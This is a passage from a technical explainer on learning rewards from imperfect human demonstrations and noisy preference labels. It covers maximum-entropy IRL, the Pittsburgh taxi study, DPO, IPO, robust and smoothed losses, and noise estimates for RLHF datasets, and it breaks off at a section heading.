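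Many distributions over trajectories satisfy this constraint, and the learner chooses the one with the highest entropy. The Lagrange calculation is the same as before but with one multiplier per feature, and it gives

P(ξ) = exp(θ·f(ξ)) / Z(θ)

The multipliers are the reward weights. The resulting model is the noisy-rational model with whole trajectories as the options and β fixed at 1, so careless demonstrations lead to small reward weights instead of a small β.

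The same weights also maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. The average log-likelihood is L(θ) = θ·f̃ − ln Z(θ), and its gradient is

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ξ) f(ξ)

or demonstrated features minus expected features. If the demonstrator covers more miles of motorway than the model predicts, the learner raises the weight on motorway miles, and it stops when the two averages agree. When actions have predictable results, L has no false peaks, so this procedure finds the best weights from any starting point.

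A city has far too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected features in two passes. The backward pass starts at the destination, where Z = 1, and works out for each state

Z(s) = Σₐ exp(reward for the step) × Z(next state)

Each action's share of this sum is its probability. The forward pass starts at the origin and uses these probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying each state's features by its expected visits and summing over all states gives the expected features.

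### One bad trip in ten

Suppose a commuter can choose routes of 10, 15 or 20 minutes, and travel time is the only feature. In ten demonstrations, they take the 10-minute route nine times and, by mistake, the 20-minute route once. The average travel time across the demonstrations is 11 minutes.

| Weight per minute | 10-minute route | 15-minute route | 20-minute route | Expected minutes | Demonstrated minus expected |
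|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 15.0 | −4.0 |
| −0.200 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 12.1 | −1.1 |
| −0.345 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| −0.500 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 10.4 | +0.6 |

With a weight of zero, the model's average trip time is longer than the average in the demonstrations, so the gradient is negative and the learner lowers the weight. A weight of −0.5 is too low. The two averages match at −0.345, and the negative sign correctly indicates that the commuter dislikes long journeys.

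A method that assumes perfect demonstrations must give the 10-minute and 20-minute routes the same reward, since the commuter took both. This requires a weight of zero on travel time, so one mistake in ten trips is enough to make the learned reward ignore travel time.

Practical methods are less brittle than this. Maximum margin planning, for example, looks for a reward under which the demonstrations score higher than other behaviour by a clear margin, but it tolerates some violations of that margin. Ziebart and colleagues argue that it still has serious difficulties when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. This happens often, either because the demonstrator is imperfect or because the features omit something relevant.

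The maximum-entropy model matches the commuter's average time but not the frequency of each route. It gives the 20-minute route a probability of 3% instead of 10%, and gives 15% to the 15-minute route, which the commuter never took. Without the 15-minute route, the model would match the frequencies exactly with a weight of −(ln 9)/10, or about −0.22. The weight is larger in magnitude with three routes because the commuter has also passed up a route that was only slightly slower. The fitted reward therefore depends on which alternatives the learner includes.

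The estimated weight also depends heavily on chance when there are few demonstrations. If two of the ten trips were bad instead of one, the weight would change from −0.345 to −0.21. If none were bad, the likelihood would keep rising as the weight became more negative, so no finite weight would maximise it. Penalising large weights prevents this, and the training algorithm that Ziebart and colleagues used has a similar effect.

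If the machine copies the fitted distribution, its trips average 11 minutes, the same as the commuter's. If it optimises the fitted reward, it always takes the 10-minute route. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers only copying, which keeps the extra minute that the commuter's mistake adds to the average trip.

### The taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. Over 12 weeks, the drivers covered more than 100,000 miles in over 3,000 hours. The researchers modelled the road network as more than 300,000 segments, with 900,000 possible transitions between them, and described each route by 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. They divided the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the remaining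 7,403 trips, giving each model the origin and destination of each trip.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
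| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy did significantly better than the others on every measure. It beat the best rival by only about one percentage point of shared distance, but it was much better at assigning probabilities. Its average log probability was 1.06 higher than the action-based model's, which means it typically gave the driver's actual route nearly three times the probability.

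The action-based model applies the noisy-rational formula at each junction instead of to whole routes. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. The action-based model gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, and its probabilities change for the return trip. Maximum entropy gives each route a third in both directions. Equal probabilities are an improvement if the routes are distinct, but if the two that start together hardly differ, they recreate Debreu's problem with the two buses.

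The study is good evidence that the model predicts ordinary driving but weaker evidence that it handles mistakes, because the researchers removed the noisiest trips and, to save time, fitted the model to a limited set of reasonably good routes. They also did not know what the drivers wanted, so they could test the predicted routes but not the learned reward.

Route choice remains a prominent application of IRL. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 project that fitted a route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommendations improved route quality worldwide by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published real-world application of IRL.

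### When outcomes are random

On a road network, a driver who turns left goes left. In many other tasks the same action can lead to different results, and the exact calculation becomes intractable. The 2008 paper replaced it with an approximation, which multiplies each trajectory's weight by the probability of its chance events:

P(ξ) ≈ exp(θ·f(ξ)) / Z × Π P(s′ | s, a)

The product runs over the steps of the trajectory, and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The formula assumes, as Ziebart and colleagues stated, that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. When the effect is large, the formula counts chance outcomes as the person's choices.

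Gleave and Toyer demonstrate this with a simplified version of an example from the thesis of Ziebart (2010), *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. A traveller can take a safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in an accident worth −100. Without discounting, the formula gives the three possible journeys these weights:

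- safe path: exp(1) = 2.72
- shortcut, lucky: 0.5 × exp(1) = 1.36
- shortcut, unlucky: 0.5 × exp(−100), or practically zero

The predicted probability of taking the shortcut is therefore 1.36/4.08, or a third, even though the shortcut is worth −49.5 on average. However large the penalty for an accident, this probability never falls below a third, because the accident's weight is already negligible. If almost nobody in the demonstrations takes the shortcut, the model can match that only with a reward that penalises something other than the accident, such as taking the shortcut itself.

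Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the fault to how such a model values an action with uncertain results. Let V(s′) be the value of arriving in state s′. The model calculates

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′))

and the exponential lets one excellent outcome dominate the sum, however bad the others are. In the example, the shortcut comes out at ln(0.5 × exp(1)), or 0.31, which is only 0.69 less than the safe path. It is as if the traveller could buy good luck for 0.69 units of reward.

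### Maximum causal entropy

The repair changes which entropy the learner maximises. The entropy of a whole trajectory has two parts: the spread of the person's actions and the spread of the chance events. Maximising the total therefore favours actions with unpredictable results. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the second part "bonus entropy". Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, remove it by maximising the causal entropy instead:

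H(A‖S) = Σₜ H(Aₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁)

Each term measures how uncertain the person's action Aₜ is, given the states up to that moment and the person's earlier actions. It does not depend on later events, so the model cannot use random outcomes that the person has not yet seen.

Maximising causal entropy while matching the average features gives the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s, a) = θ·f(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

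V(s) = ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The learner solves these equations backwards from the last step, where Q is the immediate reward. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then continuing as the model predicts, including a bonus for entropy along the way. V(s) is a "soft" maximum of Q over the available actions, and is always somewhat larger than the best Q. The policy π is the noisy-rational model applied to Q. If the soft maximum is replaced with an ordinary one, the first two equations become the standard Bellman equations for a perfect planner.

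The main change is that the first line takes an ordinary average over chance outcomes. The shortcut now has a Q of −49.5 and the safe path a Q of 1, so the probability of choosing the shortcut falls to about 10⁻²². The gradient is still demonstrated features minus expected features, so the learning procedure is otherwise unchanged. When outcomes are certain, the equations reduce to the 2008 model.

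Maximum causal entropy also keeps Grünwald and Dawid's worst-case guarantee. Its model has the smallest worst-case log loss among predictors that see the states one at a time. Maximising ordinary entropy does not give this guarantee. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) corrects an earlier formula for random environments that missed this distinction and used the plain reward where the soft Q-values belong.

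Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested the causal model on simulated games of pursuit and evasion, in which three players moved around a small grid and their moves sometimes failed. Across six versions of the game, the model consistently predicted the players' actions better than the older approach.

In another experiment, they added noise to the actions of a good controller for a simulated helicopter, so that it hovered badly, and recorded five flights. Maximum margin planning learned a cost function that led to poor flying, because no cost function made flights like these optimal. The best controller under the cost function learned by maximum causal entropy always flew at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. The test was favourable because the flaws were random disturbances around good flying. Demonstrations from a pilot with a wrong idea of how to hover would have been harder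 to learn from.

### Scaling up

Solving the soft Bellman equations requires a list of states and a model of how actions change them, which a robot arm or a camera image doesn't provide. Researchers have scaled the method by approximating the expected features instead of calculating them exactly.

Guided cost learning samples trajectories from a policy q that is easy to run and weights each by exp(r(ξ))/q(ξ) to correct for how often q produces it. Between reward updates, a few steps of reinforcement learning move q towards trajectories that score highly under the current reward, making the samples more useful.

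Adversarial IRL avoids those weights by training two components against each other. A classifier with a learned score F(s, a) estimates the probability that an action came from the demonstrator and not from the machine's policy:

D(s, a) = exp(F(s, a)) / (exp(F(s, a)) + π(a | s))

The policy is trained to fool the classifier. If the process converges, the policy matches the demonstrator's and F(s, a) equals the log of the demonstrator's action probability. If a commuter has only the 10-minute and 20-minute routes and mistakenly takes the slower one on one trip in ten, F would be −0.11 for the fast route and −2.30 for the slow one. The gap of 2.2 equals ten extra minutes at 0.22 per minute.

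According to Gleave and Toyer, both methods have handled simulated robot control, and adversarial IRL has also learned some Atari games. But guided cost learning and many of the theoretical results for adversarial IRL assume that actions have predictable outcomes, the same limitation as the 2008 model. The feature-matching argument also no longer applies when a neural network replaces the weighted sum of features, although the replacement seems to work well in practice.

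Gleave and Toyer warn of another problem with benchmarks in which an episode ends when the robot falls over. In one such task, a fixed positive reward for every step before the fall is enough to produce movement that looks competent. Some network designs force the learned reward to be positive, so a good score may not be evidence that the method learned anything from the demonstrations.

### Which mistakes the method absorbs

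The method handles mistakes well if they behave like noise in the noisy-rational model, where the only pattern is that worse mistakes are rarer. Such mistakes shrink the learned weights without changing which option looks best. The errors need not follow the formula exactly. In another simulation, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey gave a car mechanic errors with a bell-shaped distribution instead of Gumbel noise. Their model still predicted the mechanic's tests and repairs better than one that only counted past behaviour, even with a tenth of the training data.

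A mistake that correlates with a feature changes the learned reward. Suppose ten commuters choose between the 10-minute and 20-minute routes, but five of them don't know that the faster one has opened. Those five always take the slower route, and the other five take it once in ten trips. Overall, 55% of trips take the slower route, so the fitted weight on travel time is +0.02 per minute, as if people slightly preferred longer trips. This happens because the model can't represent ignorance of an option and attributes its effects to preference.

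Omitted features have a similar effect. If a commuter takes the slow route to run an errand and the features don't include errands, the fitted dislike of long journeys will be weaker than the true one, even though the commuter made no mistake.

Another error is inferring too much from what no demonstrator did. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) use maximum-entropy IRL to learn several people's preferences and the hard limits they all share. Their algorithm groups unlabelled demonstrations and fits separate weights for each group. It then marks a state that no one visited as forbidden if removing it makes the demonstrations sufficiently more likely.

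One experiment used a six-by-six grid with 20 demonstrations, half from an expert who liked grass and half from one who liked rocks. The algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary squares that neither expert had happened to cross.

In the earlier example, the log-likelihood of the commuter's ten trips is −5.4 with all three routes available. If the learner removes the untaken 15-minute route and refits the weight, it rises to −3.3. The trips become more probable because fewer routes share the probability, even though the commuter gave no sign that the route was closed. Shah and colleagues require the improvement to exceed a threshold, which rejects weak cases but cannot distinguish a forbidden route from an unpopular one.

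### Demonstrators who are still learning

The methods so far assume that a person's habits stay the same throughout the demonstrations. But someone new to a city gets better at driving across it and makes fewer mistakes over time. Suppose a newcomer choosing between the 10-minute and 20-minute routes picks the slow one on five of the first ten trips and on one trip in ten after that. After 20 trips, the standard method gives a weight of −0.085 per minute. After 100 trips, it gives −0.18, still short of the −0.22 that fits the settled habit.

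In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can recover in this situation if they see the person's actions but not the rewards the person receives. The answer depends on what the observer can assume about how the person learns.

A weak assumption is that the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that their average regret per choice shrinks towards zero as they make more choices. Their regret after T choices is the reward they would have collected by always choosing the best option, minus the reward they did collect. The assumption does not constrain how they explore or which mistakes they make.

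Under this assumption, the observer can still find a good option by predicting a reward of 1 for the person's last action and 0 for everything else. Acting on these predictions means copying the person one step behind. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the person's regret is at most f(T), the observer's total regret is at most 1 + f(T).

The observer cannot learn the rest of the reward. Suppose the person always picks the first of three options. They have no regret whether the rewards are 1, 0 and 0 or all 1/3. The distance between these two reward functions is 0.82, so any guess is at least 0.41 away from one of them, however long the observer watches. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this. An observer who knows only the favourite option cannot advise the person when that option is unavailable.

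The noisy-rational assumption is stronger. At each step, the person chooses according to their current estimates of the rewards, with a known β, and those estimates gradually approach the truth. The observer can then invert the formula. If p(a) is the proportion of choices so far that went to option a, the estimated reward is

R(a) = (1/β) ln p(a) + constant

With β = 2, proportions of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 give reward gaps of about 0.5 between neighbouring options, which recovers the rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 from the earlier example up to a constant. If the person's total estimation error grows no faster than √T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster than √T, so its average error per step shrinks towards zero.

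| What the observer wants | No-regret learner | Noisy-rational learner |
|---|---|---|
| An option nearly as good as the best | Possible | Possible, once the reward estimates are accurate |
| The rewards of all the options | Impossible | Possible, if β is known and the person tries every option |

The entry for finding a good option under the noisy-rational assumption follows from the accuracy of the estimated rewards, because the option with the highest estimate is worse than the best option by at most twice the largest error in the estimates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture a sharper guarantee but do not prove it. They extend the positive results to tasks with many states, where the observer's accuracy in each state depends on how often the person visits it.

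The two assumptions lead to different answers because mistakes carry information only if the observer knows what produces them. A noisy-rational person picks a slightly worse option more often than a much worse one, so the observer can infer from the frequencies how much worse each option is, whereas a no-regret learner may make mistakes in any pattern or make none.

Even when demonstrators are noisily rational, the reward is harder to recover from more skilled ones, because they choose the worst option less often and the observer takes longer to learn how bad it is. The error bound grows with the reciprocal of the smallest choice probability. For these three options, that reciprocal is about 11 at β = 2 and about 22,000 at β = 10.

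These theorems are about idealised learners and use no human data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the noisy-rational assumption does not capture people's limited ability to reason.

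## Learning from comparisons when some labels are wrong

A comparison records only which of two options someone preferred, so a mistake reverses its meaning, whereas a demonstration that includes a mistake can still show roughly what the person wants. Preference datasets contain many thousands of comparisons, usually with one label per pair, and nothing in a reversed label distinguishes it from a correct one.

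### The Bradley–Terry loss

Suppose an annotator prefers response y_w to response y_l for a prompt x. The reward margin is m = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l), and the Bradley–Terry model gives this label probability σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)), where σ is the logistic function. This sets β to 1, which only fixes the units of reward. The model also has a maximum-entropy justification. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that it has the highest total entropy among all models of pairwise contests with the same average scores.

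Developers fit a reward model by minimising the average, over all labels, of

loss = −ln σ(m)

The slope of this loss measures how strongly a label changes the margin during training. Suppose the reward model scores the better of two responses 2 points higher. A correct label then raises the margin with a strength of 1 − σ(2), or about 0.12, while a wrong label lowers it with a strength of σ(2), or about 0.88. The wrong label's effect is e², or about 7.4, times as strong, and at a margin of m the ratio is eᵐ. As the reward model improves and its margins grow, each wrong label therefore gains influence relative to the correct ones.

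The strong pull of a contrary label is reasonable if people's choices follow the model. When annotators prefer the better response nine times out of ten, the pulls balance at a margin of ln 9, or about 2.20, where the predicted probability of a contrary label is one in ten. The contrary label's pull stops the margin from growing further. It does harm when the label is wrong for a reason that the model doesn't include, such as a misclick.

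### From labels straight to a policy

In RLHF, a wrong label changes the reward model first, and the reward model then changes the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the intermediate step. It starts from the closed-form policy for KL-penalised training,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

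r(x, y) = τ ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + τ ln Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the margin:

m = τ [ln(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − ln(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))]

Substituting this margin into −ln σ(m) gives the DPO loss. Developers minimise it by adjusting π itself, so the language model's probabilities replace a reward model.

A label error now acts directly on those probabilities. Suppose the reference policy makes two responses equally likely and τ is 0.5. A margin of 4 makes the better response exp(4/0.5), or about 2,981, times as likely as the worse one. If label errors halve the fitted margin, the ratio falls to about 55. Ideal two-stage training would reach the same policy from the same labels, but would also produce a reward model that developers can test before they use it.

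### Unanimous labels

The loss −ln σ(m) keeps falling as the margin m grows, so if every label for a pair agrees, no finite margin is best. Fang and colleagues describe the general case, in which an option that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite fitted reward. A finite fit exists only if, for every way of dividing the options into two groups, each group contains an option that has beaten one from the other group. Preference datasets usually fail this condition, because a pair with a single label can't have conflicting labels. Developers limit the margins by stopping training early or penalising large rewards, and a network that scores thousands of responses with the same parameters can't adjust each margin independently.

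For DPO, an infinite margin means that the rejected response's probability goes to zero whatever the value of τ, so the penalty no longer keeps the policy near its reference. Azar and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 and proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in reply. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, write the two methods as one procedure with different losses. In place of −ln σ(m), IPO uses

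loss = (m − ½)²

which is smallest at m = ½. Unanimous labels now have a finite target and τ matters again. From equal starting probabilities, the preferred response ends up exp(1/(2τ)) times as likely as the other, which is 2.7 times for τ = 0.5 and 148 times for τ = 0.1. IPO limits how far the policy moves on the strength of a few labels, but it has no means of telling a wrong label from a correct one.

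### Choice noise and flips

Choice noise is the inconsistency that the Bradley–Terry model expects, which becomes rarer as the margin grows. A flip reverses the label whatever the options are, as when someone confuses the left and right buttons. If ε is the flip rate and m is the true margin, the better response wins a share of the labels equal to

ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(m)

An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit attributes the whole share of labels favoring the better option to choice noise, even when some labels are flipped. With a 10% flip rate and a true margin of 4, that share is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.982, or 0.886, and the fitted margin is ln(0.886/0.114), or about 2.05. The table compares flips with the extra choice noise that arises when the annotators' β is 0.5 but the learner assumes 1.

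| True margin | Fitted margin, 10% flips | Fitted margin, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 2.19 | 4.00 |

Extra choice noise halves every margin, so developers can cancel its effect on the policy by halving τ. Flipped labels shrink large margins the most, and no estimated margin can exceed ln 9, or 2.20. The estimates then barely separate a serious flaw from a catastrophic one. Collecting more data doesn't correct the error, because flips on clear-cut pairs nearly always favour the worse response and so don't cancel out. More labels only bring the estimate closer to 2.05.

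The compressed margins are also inconsistent with one another. If response A beats B by 4 and B beats C by 4, then A beats C by 8. When 10% of the labels are flipped, they imply margins of 2.05 for the first two pairs and 2.19 for A over C, and no set of rewards can produce all three. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the fitted margins are 1.57, 1.57 and 3.13.

Label flips affect IPO's margins more uniformly. If a share p of the labels favours one response, IPO's optimal margin for that response is p − ½, and a flip rate of ε multiplies this margin by 1 − 2ε. A 10% flip rate therefore shrinks every IPO margin by 20%.

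### Correcting for a known flip rate

The most direct correction is to put the flips into the model. When Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons in 2017, they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Half of all random answers are right, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5%, and the loss becomes

loss = −ln(0.05 + 0.9 σ(m))

A wrong label that contradicts a margin of 4 now produces a gradient of size 0.24 instead of 0.98, because the model allows for labeling errors. With the right flip rate and enough labels, the fit recovers the true margin. But correct labels are also discounted when the reward model is confidently wrong, so its mistakes take longer to fix.

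Label smoothing, known as conservative DPO when applied to a policy, mixes the loss for the recorded label with the loss for the opposite label:

loss = (1 − ε)(−ln σ(m)) + ε(−ln σ(−m))

At a margin of 2 with ε = 0.2, the smoothed loss is 0.8 × 0.127 + 0.2 × 2.127, or 0.53. When the labels are unanimous, smoothing keeps the best margin finite, at ln 4, or 1.39. But it does not correct for flipped labels, because flips already move the labels towards an even split and smoothing moves them further. With a 10% flip rate and a true margin of 4, smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers the fitted margin from 2.05 to 1.44.

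Robust DPO subtracts the second term instead of adding it, and rescales the result:

loss = [(1 − ε)(−ln σ(m)) − ε(−ln σ(−m))] / (1 − 2ε)

At the same margin and flip rate, a correct label has a loss of (0.8 × 0.127 − 0.2 × 2.127)/0.6, or −0.540. A flipped label has a loss of (0.8 × 2.127 − 0.2 × 0.127)/0.6, or 2.794. Four labels in five are correct, so the average loss is 0.8 × (−0.540) + 0.2 × 2.794 = 0.127, which equals the loss for a correct label when there are no flips. This equality holds at every margin, so the loss is unbiased.

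That guarantee holds only on average. For a single label, the first term shrinks to zero as the margin grows, while the subtracted term grows without limit, so the loss has no lower bound. At ε = 0.2, each further unit of margin lowers the loss by about 1/3. When a pair has many labels, the flipped ones counteract this. When it has only one, a flexible network can keep reducing the loss by enlarging the margin, and the reductions don't fade as they do with the ordinary loss.

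The next table compares the methods for ε = 0.1, assuming plenty of labels for each pair.

| Loss | Fitted margin when the true margin is 4 | Fitted margin when labels are unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 2.05 | Infinite |
| Flips included in the model | 4 | Infinite |
| Label smoothing | 1.44 | 2.20 |
| Unbiased loss | 4 | Infinite |

Zhu and colleagues tested several of these methods by flipping 30% of the labels in AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating human feedback. A separate reward model then scored the trained policies on a scale where the starting model scored zero.

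| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.66 | 2.18 |
| IPO | 2.75 | 2.15 |
| Conservative DPO | 3.18 | 2.38 |
| Robust DPO | 3.30 | 2.60 |
| PORT | 3.82 | 2.98 |

Both corrections improved on DPO. IPO made little difference, as expected from a method designed for unanimous labels. The results don't clearly show whether smoothing or the unbiased loss is better, because each method had only three runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.25. Smoothing may do well despite its bias because it also limits large margins.

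Zhu and colleagues' own method, PORT, weights individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole responses. It gives less weight to positions where the model assigns the rejected token an unusually high probability compared with the preferred one. With their settings, the weights lie between 1.11 and 2.02. Multiplying every term by more than 1 also effectively raises τ, which may explain some of the gain.

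The analysis shows that suspicious labels are hard to discount early in training because, until the model has learned to separate good responses from bad, reducing a pair's weight removes more correct information than noise. Later, when most margins are large, flipped labels contribute most of the remaining gradient, and DPO tends to memorise them.

PORT's results also depended on the type of noise. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, at a noise level of 40%, PORT produced safe responses 53% of the time when labels were flipped regardless of the responses, and 49% when errors depended on how close the two responses were. The rate for DPO was 38% in both cases.

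### How many labels are wrong

Each of these corrections requires a flip rate, which cannot be determined from agreement between annotators alone. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed about 73% of the time. That figure is consistent with a flip rate of 16% on clear-cut pairs. It is also consistent with no flips and a true margin of 1.65 for every pair, in which case the disagreement is all choice noise and no correction is needed.

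A small check by Zhu and colleagues suggests that many apparent errors are choice noise. They split 128 pairs from HH-RLHF into two groups by how clearly an untrained policy separated the responses. A reward model's ranking matched the recorded preference on 82.8% of the clearly separated pairs, but on only 59.4% of the others. Label flips unrelated to the responses would have affected both groups equally.

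*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates noise with Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
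| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The 39% for HH-RLHF is the share of labels flagged because a classifier gave them low probability, not a flip rate. If annotators independently flipped 39% of labels, two of them would agree at most 52% of the time, and no reward model could match more than 61% of new labels. A label can be flagged because it is wrong, the two responses are nearly equal, people disagree about what is better, or the classifier is poor.

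The count of label errors may also include correct comparisons. Pan and colleagues examined 321,600 samples from HH-RLHF, exactly two for each of its 160,800 training comparisons, which suggests that the tool judged responses one at a time. If so, a good response that lost to an excellent one would carry the label "rejected" and look like an error, though the comparison was right. The estimate is useful for ranking examples for a second look, and a high figure is a reason to check a dataset by hand, but it doesn't show how many of the flagged labels an expert would reverse.

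### Leaving out suspicious labels

Pan and colleagues also proposed a way to train on noisy labels without modelling how people make errors. It scores single responses as good or bad instead of comparing pairs, and uses optimal transport, a mathematical theory of the cheapest way to match one set of items to another. In each batch, the method matches labelled responses to the reward model's predictions. The cost of matching response i's label to the prediction for response j is

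cost = (distance between the responses' embeddings)² + (loss between label i and prediction j)

where an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The method has to match only a fraction κ of the batch, so it leaves out the most expensive labels and trains on the rest. If a response has the label "bad" but the model rates it and all similar responses as good, its label is expensive to match and probably drops out.

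The researchers flipped 20% of the training labels in three datasets and measured errors against unflipped test labels. Compared with ordinary training, their method reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF, and from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback. The best existing method for noisy labels had errors of 0.066, 0.062 and 0.108, so most of the benefit came from accounting for noise rather than from the particular method used. When the researchers used the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, its safety score on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

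Performance was best when κ was close to the true share of clean labels, so the method still needs an estimate of that share. It also assumes that wrong labels differ from the labels of similar responses. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail when errors follow a pattern. For example, if annotators consistently overrate long answers, the wrong labels agree with one another and the accurate ones look like outliers.

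### What more comparisons can do

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how much extra data helps when a third of the labels are wrong. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human. They drew 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts and labelled all 300,000 pairs twice, once by always choosing the response with the higher reward and once by sampling from the Bradley–Terry model. The two sets of labels differed on 33.6% of pairs.

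They then trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each model, they generated many responses to new prompts, picked the response the model scored highest, and recorded the best true reward this selection could achieve. In their theory, the achievable gain grows in proportion to √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Choice noise lowers the guaranteed size of the gain but doesn't change this growth rate.

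The formula fitted well in both conditions. For the smallest reward model, it explained 99% of the variation with clean labels and 95% with noisy ones, although ln M fitted the noisy results equally well. Both √(ln M) and ln M grow slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(ln M) by only 1.4.

A third of the labels were wrong, but they did little damage because Bradley–Terry sampling puts most errors on pairs with similar rewards, where a mistake matters little. The training loss also already accounts for these errors. If flips had reversed 33.6% of labels regardless of the options, no fitted margin could have exceeded 0.68. The experiment supports collecting more data to overcome choice noise, but it does not show what happens with flips or with real annotators.

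### Graded labels

Annotators often know how much better one response is, and a binary label discards that information. Graded labels keep it, but Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that existing ways of using the grades depend on numbers chosen by hand. One method treats the four grades from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" as probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, which amounts to label smoothing with a different ε for each grade.

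They instead learn thresholds on the reward margin. The probability that a label falls at or below a given grade is σ(ζ − m), where m is the margin and ζ is the threshold at the top of that grade. If the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 and the margin is 2, the model gives "much better" a probability of 0.27, "better" 0.35, "slightly better" 0.20, and a tie or a preference for the other response 0.18. A label one grade off is only mild evidence against the margin, compared with a label at the opposite end of the scale. Scaling up the rewards and thresholds together keeps reducing the loss on correctly ordered data, so the margins again grow without limit. The researchers penalise large thresholds to prevent this.

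The reward models were trained on HelpSteer2, which grades preferences from −3 to +3. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, a Llama model with learned thresholds made 282 errors, compared with 433 for ordinary Bradley–Terry training. The average margin on those errors was also smaller, at 0.50 instead of 3.83. Part of this difference may come from a smaller overall reward scale, because the penalty restrains the thresholds while the ordinary loss has no comparable restraint. Compared with other methods that use grades, the best version of the method had the highest average score in only three of six combinations of dataset and base model.

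The approach tolerated noise well. Shifting every label by one grade barely changed the results, because the thresholds could move to compensate. Replacing 25% of labels with random grades did no measurable harm, and the model still learned something useful at 50%. These percentages overstate the errors, because a random grade on a seven-point scale points the wrong way only three times in seven. Replacing 25% of labels therefore reverses about 11% of clear preferences.

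Grades of preference strength take extra effort to collect, so *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers strength from how quickly the person answered. Quick answers tend to indicate strong preferences, but some people are quicker than others. The method therefore ranks comparisons by speed only within groups, such as one annotator's answers, and trains the reward model to give larger margins to comparisons that were answered faster. In simulations with artificial response times, it matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training while using 61–83% as much data. This advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the times. Real response times may be less informative than simulated ones, for example when a long text takes a while to read but the choice is easy.

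### When every label is truthful

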